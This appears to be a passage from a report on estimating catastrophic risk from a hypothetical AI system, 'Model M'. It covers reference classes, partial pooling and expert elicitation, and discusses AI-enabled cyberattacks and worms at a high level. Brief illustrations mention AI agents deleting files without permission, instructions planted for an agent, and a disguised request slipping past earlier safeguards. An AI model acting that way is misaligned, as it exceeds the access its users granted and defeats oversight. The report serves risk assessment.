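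Wisakanto and colleagues begin with a survey of hazards. Assessors go through the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge and its affordances, meaning what its tools and access allow it to do, and ask what harm each could lead to. They then trace the causal path from the system to society and record their evidence and assumptions. They place likelihood and severity in broad bands, typically orders of magnitude, and a workbook combines the results into a report card. For likelihood, the method suggests this formula:

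P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Because each term is conditional on the one before, the formula doesn't assume the terms are independent. But the uncertainty ranges widen quickly when multiplied. If the three terms range from 10% to 100%, 1% to 10%, and 0.1% to 1%, the product can be anywhere from one in a million to one in a thousand. Such a thorough survey can also produce an overwhelming number of scenarios, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*.

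Murray and colleagues work mostly at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. Their own method has six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate those quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators of AI capability, such as benchmark scores.
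5. Estimate how each quantity changes as the indicators rise.
6. Combine the estimates into a distribution for the overall risk.

For an attack, the yearly damage is the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes in a year, times the probability of success, times the damage per success. Experts, questioned in a structured way, give a most likely value and a range for each quantity. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws one value at random from each range, multiplies them, and repeats this many thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is.

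Suppose the middle estimates for fraud using Model M are 100 groups, two campaigns each, a 5% chance of success and $20 million per success. Multiplied together, they give $200 million a year. Suppose also that the analyst is 90% confident that each of the four figures is correct to within a factor of three, and uses a bell curve on a logarithmic scale for each.

| How the four errors are related | 90% range for yearly damage | Chance of more than $1 billion |
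|---|---|---|
| Independent | $22 million to $1.8 billion | 11% |
| All move together | $2.5 million to $16 billion | 27% |

The errors might move together if, for example, the analyst has misjudged how good Model M is at fraud. A better fraud tool would attract more groups, encourage each to try more often, and help them succeed and steal more. (These are yearly totals, whereas Model M's top event requires a single campaign that takes more than $1 billion.)

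Four quantities form six pairs that could be correlated and ten form 45, but analysts usually treat every one of those correlations as zero. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) find in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook such dependencies. The remedies they review include copulas, functions that join separately estimated distributions with a chosen degree of dependence. A copula makes the assumed dependence explicit, but the analyst still has to justify it.

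In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, SaferAI researchers Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried their method on nine kinds of cyberattack. They modeled each as a Bayesian network, with steps taken from a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics. The AI of the time raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine. Depending on the scenario, AI increased the number of attackers, attempts or successes, or the damage done. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, but hope that publishing them will let experts pinpoint where they disagree.

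### A model of computer worms

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) models the risk as depending on how many attackers are able to release a worm that destroys data, how willing they are to do so, and how much damage it would do. In this model, the hardest step is developing an "elite exploit", an attack on widely used software that spreads without a user's help and gives the attacker a high level of control.

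A leak in 2017 came close to being an experiment on this point. That April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released elite exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, attackers had used them in the WannaCry and NotPetya worms, which Halstead and Righetti estimate caused roughly $1 billion and $10 billion in damage. Attackers who had been unable or unwilling to develop such exploits themselves were evidently ready to use them.

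Halstead and Righetti then asked what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months. Their model implies that expected damage from the first major worm would rise by about $1–10 billion a year. In case the model was wrong, they also asked cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters to estimate the overall risk directly, and those answers implied a three- to fivefold increase. The agreement is only partly reassuring, because the respondents had read an earlier version of the report.

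Each survey round had only 17 to 21 respondents, and they disagreed widely about how willing states would be to release a worm. The figures also assume that anyone can download the AI without safeguards, so they don't apply directly to Model M, whose weights are not public. The median forecasts for when AI would reach this level were 2029 and 2031. Halstead and Righetti now think those dates are too late, because Anthropic's Mythos model proved far better at developing exploits than the AI available when the survey began.

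### Pathways nobody listed

Analysts can add up only the pathways that somebody has thought of. The Reactor Safety Study acknowledged that it couldn't prove it had included every accident, but it considered an important omission unlikely because the fuel has to melt in any accident that releases a large amount of radioactivity. Even so, Lewis and colleagues doubted the study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk.

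Model M has no equivalent of melting fuel in a reactor, because customers can connect it to almost any software. The grid example covers planted instructions but leaves out other possibilities, such as two electricity companies' agents reacting to each other's price changes until the grid becomes unstable.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way to find such gaps. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An estimate based only on past events leaves out the last two groups. In their scheme, one team writes detailed scenarios, and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers combine the results, and the cycle repeats.

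American insurers do something similar for terrorism. The government has asked them to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning, with the wind from the south-west. Underwriters can calculate losses from details this specific. But the chance of that exact bombing is practically zero, so a useful probability has to cover a class of similar attacks, and the analyst has to make sure the classes don't overlap.

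Suppose the writers describe a kind of catastrophe involving the two electricity companies' agents, and the underwriters put its yearly chance at 3 in 100,000. This raises the total for the grid from 8 to 11 in 100,000, which is above the developer's tolerance of 10. The process can also lower an estimate, because the writers have to turn a vague fear of collapse into a sequence of causes, and the underwriters may find that one step is very unlikely.

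Carpenter and colleagues support their proposal with a mathematical model in which it produces more complete estimates than historical data alone. They advise keeping the scenario writers and the underwriters independent, so that the writers don't estimate the probability of their own scenarios. The underwriters would still have no loss records for most AI scenarios, so their probabilities would be judgements. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the process cannot remove all deep uncertainty. Nobody can estimate the probability of a scenario the writers have missed, so an assessor also has to leave some probability for the tree being incomplete or wrong.

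## Borrowing failure rates from comparable systems

An analyst can also count how often comparable systems have caused a disaster, without modeling the steps that lead to one. This count includes disasters from causes nobody had listed, which a tree leaves out. The analyst first chooses a set of comparable systems, or reference class, which is usually the hardest part, then works out what share of them failed and adjusts that share for how the new system differs.

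### One system, many classes

Model M belongs to the classes of frontier models, software and its company's products, and each class has its own failure rate. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing which class to use the reference class problem. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, a 2025 paper on statistical prediction, traces the problem to Hans Reichenbach's 1949 work and refers readers to Alan Hájek's 2007 paper for a modern treatment.

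An analyst can turn the record of a class into an estimate with a simple formula:

(failures + 0.5) / (cases + 1)

The extra half failure comes from the same prior that kept the check valves' estimate above zero. The table applies the formula to invented counts, where each case is one product's first year of use.

| Reference class | Cases | Catastrophes | Estimate for Model M |
|---|---|---|---|
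| Earlier frontier models | 12 | 0 | 3.8% |
| Software that can disrupt critical services | 400 | 1 | 0.37% |
| All major software releases | 10,000 | 1 | 0.015% |

The estimated failure rate for Model M varies about 250-fold depending on the reference class. The developer's tolerance is 0.01%, so the estimate is either 1.5 times or nearly 400 times that limit.

Most of the 10,000 software releases could not have killed 50 people however badly they failed, so including them lowers the estimated rate but adds little information about Model M. The 12 frontier models are more like Model M, but there are too few of them. Even if one release in 100 led to a catastrophe, there would be an 89% chance of seeing none in 12 releases. The 3.8% estimate therefore comes mostly from the added half failure, and another common prior, one failure in two imaginary cases, would give 7.1%. The formula would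 give 1 in 10,000 only after about 5,000 frontier models had been released without a catastrophe.

More computing power does not remove the reference class problem for a single case. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem when someone makes many predictions at once, as a bank does for its loan applicants, but cannot solve it for one individual.

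### Candidate classes

Earlier models from the same developer share Model M's training methods and many of its users. But each new model is usually more capable than the last, so a clean record mostly shows how less capable models behaved. The record may also miss flaws. MIRI's essay distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare that the driver discovers only when they need it. If an unusual wording would get an earlier model to help build a weapon, that model has a hidden failure even if nobody has tried the wording.

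Safety-critical software has a much better record. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) notes that Airbus flight control systems have had massive use with apparently no critical failure. Engineers can argue that some systems of this kind are simple enough that they may have got the design completely right. Nobody can argue that about a large neural network, so borrowing the aircraft rate for Model M would be hard to defend.

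Like Model M, autonomous vehicles use software that learns from data and works in open environments. Their operators can count crashes per million miles. But a crash seldom kills more than a few people, so even a complete crash record might contain no example of Model M's top event. The record would be more useful for estimating how often an update makes learned software worse.

Reactor accidents are closer in scale to a catastrophic AI failure. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, count three core-melt accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate. The first two happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, which implies a rate ten times the estimate.

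These ratios also depend on which accidents are counted and how. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, so counting reactors instead of accidents would give one in 3,000. Including Chernobyl is also a choice, because it was a Soviet design and the study had estimated the risk for American ones. Jackson and colleagues also point out that a reactor's possible failures are easier to list than a frontier model's.

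### First flights of new rockets

The most developed practice for estimating how likely a system is to fail when it has never run comes from rocketry, because regulators must judge the danger to people on the ground before launch. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005), analysts assessing a rocket with fewer than two flights start from earlier vehicles that companies "developed and launched in similar circumstances". They can compare the vehicles by design, development process, team experience, the company's record with similar rockets, and country.

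There are too few new rockets to sort by all five, but the developer's experience mattered a great deal. From 1980 to 2002, companies with no previous successful launch failed in 8 of 11 attempts, while experienced developers failed in 5 of 18 attempts with new rockets.

The guide deliberately starts with a high estimate, the upper end of a 60% confidence interval, which leaves roughly a 20% chance that the true failure rate is higher. This puts the starting estimate at about 86% for a newcomer's first flight and about 40% for an experienced company's, compared with raw rates of 73% and 28%. The regulator can then adjust the estimate for other evidence, such as the quality of the engineering.

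Once a rocket has flown twice, its own record replaces the borrowed rate, and any adjustments must stay within the range that the record supports. A rocket with two failures in eight flights gets an estimated failure probability of 28%, and no argument about better engineering can bring it below 10%. A regulator could similarly limit how far developers' arguments can lower the estimates for their models.

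The FAA also allows other methods for new rockets, including some Bayesian ones. It cites a 2004 paper by Guikema and Paté-Cornell as an example of combining the general flight record with qualitative measures of the developer.

In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, written for NASA, Cross and Vesely (2018) used a different reference class. They counted 15 failures in 151 first and second flights by experienced American developers, or about 10%, compared with 28% in the FAA's figures for experienced developers. Part of the gap probably comes from the definition of "new", since Cross and Vesely include existing rockets with a significant change, such as a different engine. The failure rate also depends on the period. Seradata's *Maiden flights are becoming more reliable* gives a 50% loss rate for the first flights of brand-new rockets since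 1990, but only 3 losses in 10 for those since 2000.

Cross and Vesely also adjust their rate part by part. They combine the early failure rates of engines, boosters, electronics and other parts for a hypothetical two-stage rocket, and get a total of 13.4%. Then they credit five flights to the parts that have a good history on other rockets, which cuts the upper-stage engines' contribution from 4.0% to 0.5%. New designs get no credit, and neither do the electronics, because their software is unique to the rocket. The total falls to 9.0%.

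An analyst could treat Model M in the same way, giving credit to an output filter that has worked well with earlier models but none to the newly trained network. The analyst would need some caution in crediting the filter, because its record comes from screening the answers of less capable models. Cross and Vesely warn that rockets with new technology may fail in ways that no earlier rocket has.

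### The Space Shuttle

NASA's managers argued that the failure record of earlier rockets did not apply to the Space Shuttle. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger in January 1986, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. Feynman points out in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that, at the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

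A range safety officer had estimated the reliability of solid-fuel rockets from nearly 2,900 earlier flights, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman adjusted this to perhaps 1 in 50 for mature rockets, since many failures came from design errors that engineers fixed after the first few flights. He thought special care with parts and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably not achievable.

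NASA officials replied that those rockets had no crews, and that for a manned vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be. Carrying a crew is a reason to build a rocket more carefully, but it isn't evidence of how much safer the rocket has become. A developer who disregarded the failure record of earlier models because Model M had undergone "safety training" would make the same mistake, unless the developer could show how much that training reduced failures.

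The engineers also disagreed with each other. For the main engines alone, the manufacturer's engineers estimated a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, those at NASA's Marshall center estimated 1 in 300, and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable. The shuttle eventually flew 135 missions and lost two crews, a rate of about 1 in 68. The adjusted rocket record was much closer to this rate than the managers' estimate was.

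NASA later used 30 years of experience to estimate what the shuttle's risk had been at each stage. It put the first flight's chance of killing its crew at 1 in 12, a figure Benjamin and colleagues reproduce. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, despite a run of successes, because NASA had not dealt with the main causes of that risk.

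Benjamin and colleagues compare the total risk early in a programme with the risk that a detailed analysis could have identified at the time. The total was about 3 times the identifiable risk for the Atlas rocket, 5 times for the shuttle just before the Challenger flight, and 10 times for the Soviet Soyuz family. For the Delta rocket, the two were about equal. Delta's engineers had started from an older rocket, Thor, which failed in 5 of its first 10 launches, and replaced its unreliable parts.

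An analyst can borrow this ratio instead of the failure rate. The trees for Model M's work on the power grid gave a total of 11 in 100,000 a year. Multiplying by 3 to 10 gives 33 to 110 in 100,000, well above the tolerance even at the low end. Nobody knows whether the rocket ratio holds for AI. A ratio about as low as Delta's might be reasonable for a small revision of a well-understood model, but would be hard to justify for a model that uses new training methods.

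### Partial pooling

So far, every system in a class has had the same estimated failure rate. The opposite approach is to estimate each system's rate from its own record alone, which works badly when the record is short. For example, with a prior of one failure in two imaginary flights, a rocket that fails on its only launch gets an estimated failure rate of 67%, even if closely related rockets almost never fail.

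Partial pooling is a compromise. The analyst assumes that each system has its own failure rate, but that all these rates come from a shared distribution. The spread of that distribution determines how much the systems can tell the analyst about one another. If m is the average rate in the group, and a new system has f failures in n demands, a common version of the estimate is

(w · m + f) / (w + n)

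where w is the weight of the group's record, measured in demands. It is large if the earlier systems had similar rates and small if their rates differed widely.

Suppose agents running on the developer's earlier models deleted files without permission in an average of 4 tasks per 10,000. Model M has done so once in 5,000 test tasks, which is 2 per 10,000.

| Differences between earlier models | Weight w | Estimate for Model M, per 10,000 tasks |
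|---|---|---|
| Small | 50,000 | 3.8 |
| Moderate | 5,000 | 3.0 |
| Large | 500 | 2.2 |

Partial pooling works well for file deletions because the analyst can measure how much earlier models' deletion rates differed. If none of those models has caused a catastrophe, their records contain almost no information about how much their catastrophe rates differ, so the analyst has to assume the spread. Partial pooling also requires that the analyst has no particular reason to expect the new system to be better or worse than the rest, and there is such a reason if the developer deliberately made it more capable.

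Zhao and colleagues apply the idea to a company's way of making software. They imagine all the programs that a given development process could produce for a given problem, and treat each finished program as a random draw from them. Some of these programs are perfect, meaning they would never fail however long they ran. The assessor watches several earlier products to estimate what share of the process's output is perfect, and so how likely the next product is to be perfect.

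A developer's earlier models provide evidence about how often it produces models with a hidden flaw, which a billion sessions with Model M cannot provide. But this evidence accumulates slowly because each model counts as only one case. Even if an assessor knew that 12 earlier models had no catastrophic flaw, the formula with the half failure would give a 3.8% chance that the next one has such a flaw. In practice, the assessor knows only that the earlier models have run for a long time without failing. Zhao and colleagues allow for this uncertainty with conservative Bayesian inference, which uses the least favourable prior consistent with what the assessor can defend.

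### When an old version's record counts

Developers often release new versions and would like to reuse the evidence they gathered on the old ones, as engineers have long done for machinery. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues) describes this practice as attractive but harder to apply to software. For example, a small change to a program can introduce a fault into every copy.

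The usual argument is that the new version is at least as good as the old one, and its strength depends on how sure the assessor is of that. Suppose the old version's yearly risk of catastrophe was 1 in 10,000, and the assessor is 95% confident that Model M is no worse. If it is worse, the assessor thinks the risk could be as high as 2%. A cautious estimate is then

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0011

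or about 1 in 900. Nearly all of this comes from the 5% doubt. Even if the old version had been perfectly safe, the estimate would still be 1 in 1,000, so collecting more evidence about the old version would hardly help.

The FAA's guide lets analysts count flights of different versions of a rocket together if the versions share the same core booster. Analysts may treat a much heavier version as a separate rocket, since it faces different loads and conditions. For Model M, the nearest equivalent of a shared core is the trained network. Sessions from before a change to the billing instructions would still provide a lot of evidence about the network's tendency to delete files, but they would provide much less after the developer retrained it.

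Changes that look minor can also affect the risk of failure. To comply with a directive to stop using Freon, NASA changed how it applied insulating foam to the shuttle's external tank. More debris then struck the shuttle, and the risk of losing the crew rose by about 80%, according to a later estimate.

An assessor should usually carry over a previous model's failures more readily than its successes. If a disguised request got past the previous model's safeguards, the assessor should assume the same request works on Model M until someone tests it. But if the previous model lacked the skill to carry out a serious cyberattack, its clean record is no evidence that a model with that skill will be safe.

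### Events larger than any on record

Some catastrophes are far outside the failure record of any class of comparable systems. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* examines an AI-enabled attack that causes $100 billion in damage. Such an attack would have to black out around 100 million people for about a week, four orders of magnitude more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

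An analyst might try to extend the record with a power law, a curve on which events become rarer by a fixed factor each time their size grows tenfold. Suppose an attack as large as the biggest on record happens once in ten years. The yearly chance of one at least 10,000 times larger then depends on the steepness of the curve:

| Each tenfold increase in size makes attacks rarer by a factor of | Yearly chance of an attack 10,000 times larger |
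|---|---|
| 3.2 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 32 | 1 in 10 million |

A few small attacks can't show which curve is right, or whether one curve describes both small and large attacks. GovAI's analysis suggests that one curve may not fit both. It considers two routes to the $100 billion blackout, neither of which has a single narrow technical bottleneck. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or they could set off a cascading blackout and then keep the power off. The main constraint appears to be organisational, because they would have to coordinate many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets, and an attack on one utility doesn't test that ability.

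GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards aimed specifically at it. AI that enabled less skilled attackers to carry out such an attack would probably pose worse dangers in other areas. The most capable states may already be able to carry one out, but fear of retaliation appears to restrain them outside open conflict. A $10 billion attack seems qualitatively easier and may be a more useful threshold.

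Model M's top event starts at $1 billion in damage. If damage grew in proportion to disruption, reaching that threshold would take about 100 times the disruption of the largest recorded attack, which is still a long extrapolation from the records. The records are more useful for estimating how often individual steps occur, such as attackers getting into a utility's network, than how often the whole event occurs.

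### Why use analogies at all

A borrowed rate has many faults, but the usual alternative is a judgement with no record behind it, which can be badly wrong, as the estimates of NASA's managers were. Detailed risk models also tend to underestimate the danger of a rocket's early flights, Cross and Vesely find, because they describe a mature vehicle whose design errors engineers have mostly found and fixed. Cross and Vesely consider the flight record a much better guide to the first few launches.

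Independent reviewers of a draft of the FAA's guide accepted a similar compromise. They found that parts of the method departed from strict classical statistics, but judged it valid given that directly relevant data were too scarce for a strict approach. They also liked that it was simple and tended to err on the side of caution.

An analyst is less likely to pick a reference class for its convenient result if they choose several classes before calculating any rates, give reasons for each, and report all the results. For Model M, the invented counts for the three classes give a starting range of 0.015% to 3.8%. The whole range is above the developer's tolerance of 0.01%, so any argument that Model M meets that tolerance has to use evidence about the model itself, its safeguards and the people who might misuse it.

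## Asking experts for probabilities

Some of the evidence about Model M has never been written down. A control-room operator has a sense of how often colleagues catch a bad command in time, and a fraud investigator has a sense of how many gangs could run a billion-dollar campaign, but neither has failure records. Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for getting such people to state probabilities and combining their answers.

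Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, give the toxicity of a new substance in humans as an ideal subject for the procedure, because scientists could measure it in theory but not in practice, and experts may be able to reason from its effects on other organisms. They also repeat risk analyst Granger Morgan's warning that nobody may have the expertise to predict an outcome that depends heavily on people's behaviour. A panel is therefore likely to be more useful for estimating how well Model M's safeguards work than for estimating how many groups will attempt a mass-casualty attack next year.

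### One question from start to finish

The event tree for the power grid used a 10% probability that operators fail to restore power in time after a harmful command gets past Model M's permission check. Nobody has counted such cases, so suppose the developer asks a panel of experts to estimate the probability.

Choosing the panel by reputation works poorly. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' rankings of one another matched their years of experience and publication records, but not how well they answered questions with known answers. A better approach is to recruit for variety (operators, power engineers, blackout investigators) and find out afterwards who answers well.

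The wording of a question needs to be tested before experts answer it. SaferAI asked cybersecurity experts how AI would change the size of ransom payments, and Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, later put the same question to panels of experts simulated by language models. The background sheet gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and a payment of $550,000 when one does. The question was only about the size of the payment, but four of the five simulated experts on each panel started from $165,000, the product of the two figures. When Lorenz and Fritz stated the quantity explicitly, one panel's answers came within 6% of the human median. A person can misread a sheet in the same way and may leave no written reasoning to reveal the mistake.

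For the grid, the developer might ask, "Out of 1,000 harmful commands that get past the permission check, after how many would operators take more than 12 hours to restore power?" This wording replaces "in time" with a number and makes clear that the model and the check have already failed.

Every expert then gets the same briefing on how the system works and what investigators found after past blackouts, plus some practice in stating uncertainty as numbers. Each answers alone, so that nobody simply follows the most senior person. The analyst commonly asks for three values: the 5th percentile, which the truth has a 5% chance of falling below; the 50th, which it is equally likely to fall above or below; and the 95th, which it has a 5% chance of exceeding. One expert might answer 20, 150 and 450 commands out of 1,000. In many procedures, the experts then see one another's answers and reasons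 and revise their own in private before the analyst combines the final answers.

### Delphi, IDEA and the classical model

Three procedures are in common use, and they differ mainly in how much the experts interact and in how the analyst combines their answers.

| | Delphi | IDEA | Classical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact between experts | Anonymous, through a facilitator, over several rounds | Open discussion between two private rounds | None required |
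| Usual form of answer | Varies | Lowest and highest plausible values, best guess, and confidence that the truth lies between | 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles |
| Combined answer | Consensus or a simple average | Average of the second-round answers | Average weighted by performance on seed questions |

In the Delphi method, which the research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s, experts give anonymous estimates with written reasons, then revise them after seeing the group's answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the written reasons can reveal that someone has misunderstood a definition. But people may move towards the group's average just because it is the average, so the estimates can converge without becoming more accurate.

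IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Unusually, it lets experts choose their own confidence level, so one might say "between 50 and 300, and I'm 70% sure". Murray and colleagues, who use IDEA at SaferAI, say this format reduces some of the biases that make experts misjudge their own confidence.

In Roger Cooke's classical model, the analyst mixes in seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn, and gives more weight to the experts who do well on them. The model doesn't aim for agreement among the experts. A panel can hold an IDEA discussion and also answer seed questions.

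### Cooke's calibration score

Seed questions should come from the experts' own field. For the grid panel, the developer might use an unpublished report on how long operators took to reverse past switching errors. General-knowledge questions are unsuitable because experts answer them no better than other people, and Colson and Cooke report that scores on them don't predict how well someone judges questions in their own field.

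An expert's three percentiles divide the possible answers to each question into four bins. If the expert's uncertainty is accurate, the truth falls into the bins with probabilities p of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Let s be the share of the N true answers that actually fell into each bin. The analyst calculates

T = 2N · Σ s · ln(s / p)

where an empty bin adds zero. The calibration score is the chance that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is at least as large as T. Roughly, it is the chance that an expert with accurate percentiles would do this badly through bad luck.

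Suppose expert B answers ten seed questions, and the truths fall 3, 2, 2 and 3 across the bins. Six of them lie outside B's 90% ranges, when B should expect only one. The calculation is

T = 20 × (0.3 ln 6 + 0.2 ln 0.444 + 0.2 ln 0.444 + 0.3 ln 6) ≈ 15.0

which gives a score of about 0.002. Expert A's truths fall 1, 4, 5 and 0, so T is about 1.5 and the score about 0.68.

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving enormous ranges, so Cooke multiplies that score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Information scores within a study typically differ by a factor of about three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude. An expert whose narrow ranges often miss the true values therefore still gets a low combined score.

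| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Weight | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Average estimate of operators' failure rate | 20% | 3% |

With equal weights, the panel's estimate is 11.5%. The grid pathway would then add about 9 in 100,000 a year to the probability of Model M's top event, just within the developer's tolerance of 10 in 100,000. With Cooke's weights, the estimate is almost 20% and the pathway would add about 16 in 100,000 a year, so Model M would fail.

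In practice the analyst also sets a minimum calibration score and gives no weight to experts who fall below it. The analyst usually chooses the minimum that gives the combined panel the best score on the seed questions, which often leaves only one or two experts with any influence.

### How well experts do

Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 professional studies from 2006 to early 2015, in which about 320 established specialists each answered between 7 and 17 seed questions in their own fields. Only 87 of them, or 27%, scored above 0.05, a conventional threshold for treating the mismatch between an expert's probabilities and the true answers as compatible with chance. More than half scored below 0.005.

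In a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, nine experts answered 13 seed questions, and their calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion. Cooke's method gave all the weight to two of them. This weighted combination scored 0.93 on the seed questions, while the equal-weight combination scored 0.04. The two combinations gave similar middle estimates for the damage, but the equal-weight ranges were about a third wider.

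Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weights beat equal weights in all but one of the 33 studies. But that comparison favours performance weights because it tested them on the same seed questions used to set them. Colson and Cooke therefore also set the weights using some of the seed questions and tested them on the rest.

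The weighted panels were less well calibrated than the equal-weight panels on seed questions that were not used to set the weights. Even when 80% of the seed questions were used to set the weights, the weighted panels' calibration score was only 75% of the equal-weight panels' score. But their answers were about twice as informative, and the product of their calibration and information scores was higher in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result that one-sided would occur about once in 1,000 times.

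Performance weighting thus gives narrower ranges that contain the truth somewhat less often. That trade-off is good for estimating the cost of invasive fish but worse for estimating the probability of a catastrophe, where the most dangerous mistake is to rule out a high value that turns out to be true.

### Seed questions that share a cause

Cooke's formula treats the seed questions as independent, but they often aren't. In a study of political violence, eight of the 21 seed questions were about the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. An expert who failed to foresee one worldwide surge could get all eight wrong.

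*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that this overlap gives well-calibrated experts low scores too often. Only 5% of perfectly calibrated experts should score below 0.05, but 68% did in the worst of Calleo's simulations. The simplest correction divides T by a "design effect", the factor by which the overlap shrinks the effective number of questions.

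Suppose the ten questions for the grid panel give only as much information as five independent ones. B's T then falls from 15.0 to 7.5, and its score rises from 0.002 to 0.057. A's score also rises, from 0.68 to 0.86, but B's weight still increases from under 1% to about 14%. The grid pathway's contribution falls from 16 to 14 in 100,000.

Most experts still score poorly on calibration after a correction for overlap between questions. Calleo estimates that the 21 questions on political violence provided about as much information as 11 independent ones. Correcting for this raised the experts' scores by a factor of ten to a hundred, but the panel as a whole still looked poorly calibrated. Across 45 earlier studies, 75% of experts scored below 0.05 by the original formula, and 52% still would if every study's questions were counted as half their number.

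The size of the correction is also uncertain. If most of the true values turn out higher than an expert expected, one set of results can't show whether the expert is biased or a single surprise raised those values together. In Calleo's simulations, predictions made with the corrected weights were about as good as those made with the original weights, or slightly worse. The correction is mainly useful for interpreting an expert's score correctly, for instance before dismissing them from a panel.

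### Human panels on AI risk

In a pilot from early 2025, Murray and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts how likely an attacker would be to develop working malware with an AI model's help. They described each model by the hardest task it could solve on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises, and gave 25% as the chance of success without AI. Two panels gave estimates for five tasks of increasing difficulty. Both gave higher probabilities for more capable models, but by Lorenz and Fritz's calculation, the panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. A single panel would not have shown how much the estimates depended on who was asked.

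SaferAI's later panel, which followed the IDEA protocol, dealt with ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert made up to 50 estimates, covering ten quantities, such as the number of attackers and the chance of getting into a network, at five levels of AI capability. They gave a range and a written reason for each estimate. The researchers skipped steps that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, led the discussion between the two rounds of estimates.

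The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert gave an estimate that was only a third of the no-AI baseline stated in the question, and another gave the same answer for every level of capability.

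Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they might if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. A lone dissenter may be right, and the panel had no known answers to check against.

The nine experts estimated AI's effect for only one of SaferAI's nine kinds of cyberattack. Language models generated the estimates for the other eight, and one human expert reviewed them for implausible values.

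The largest of the AI panels comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. The researchers questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. The panel included risk managers at large companies and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

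Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of the group's answers and anonymous comments. Assuming no new precautions, the panel's average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% in 18 of 24 risk areas. It was 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, but 12% if governments and companies took "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures.

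These figures concern AI as a whole and a different threshold of harm, so they are not estimates for Model M. They also do not give the chance of at least one catastrophe. If 18 risks each had a probability of exactly 10%, that chance would be 10% if they always occurred together and 85% if they were independent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this combined probability, and they describe their averages as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

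### Forecasts that have come due

The Forecasting Research Institute has collected AI forecasts that it can compare with what happened. Between June and October 2022, it asked 169 people, some specialists and some superforecasters, to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

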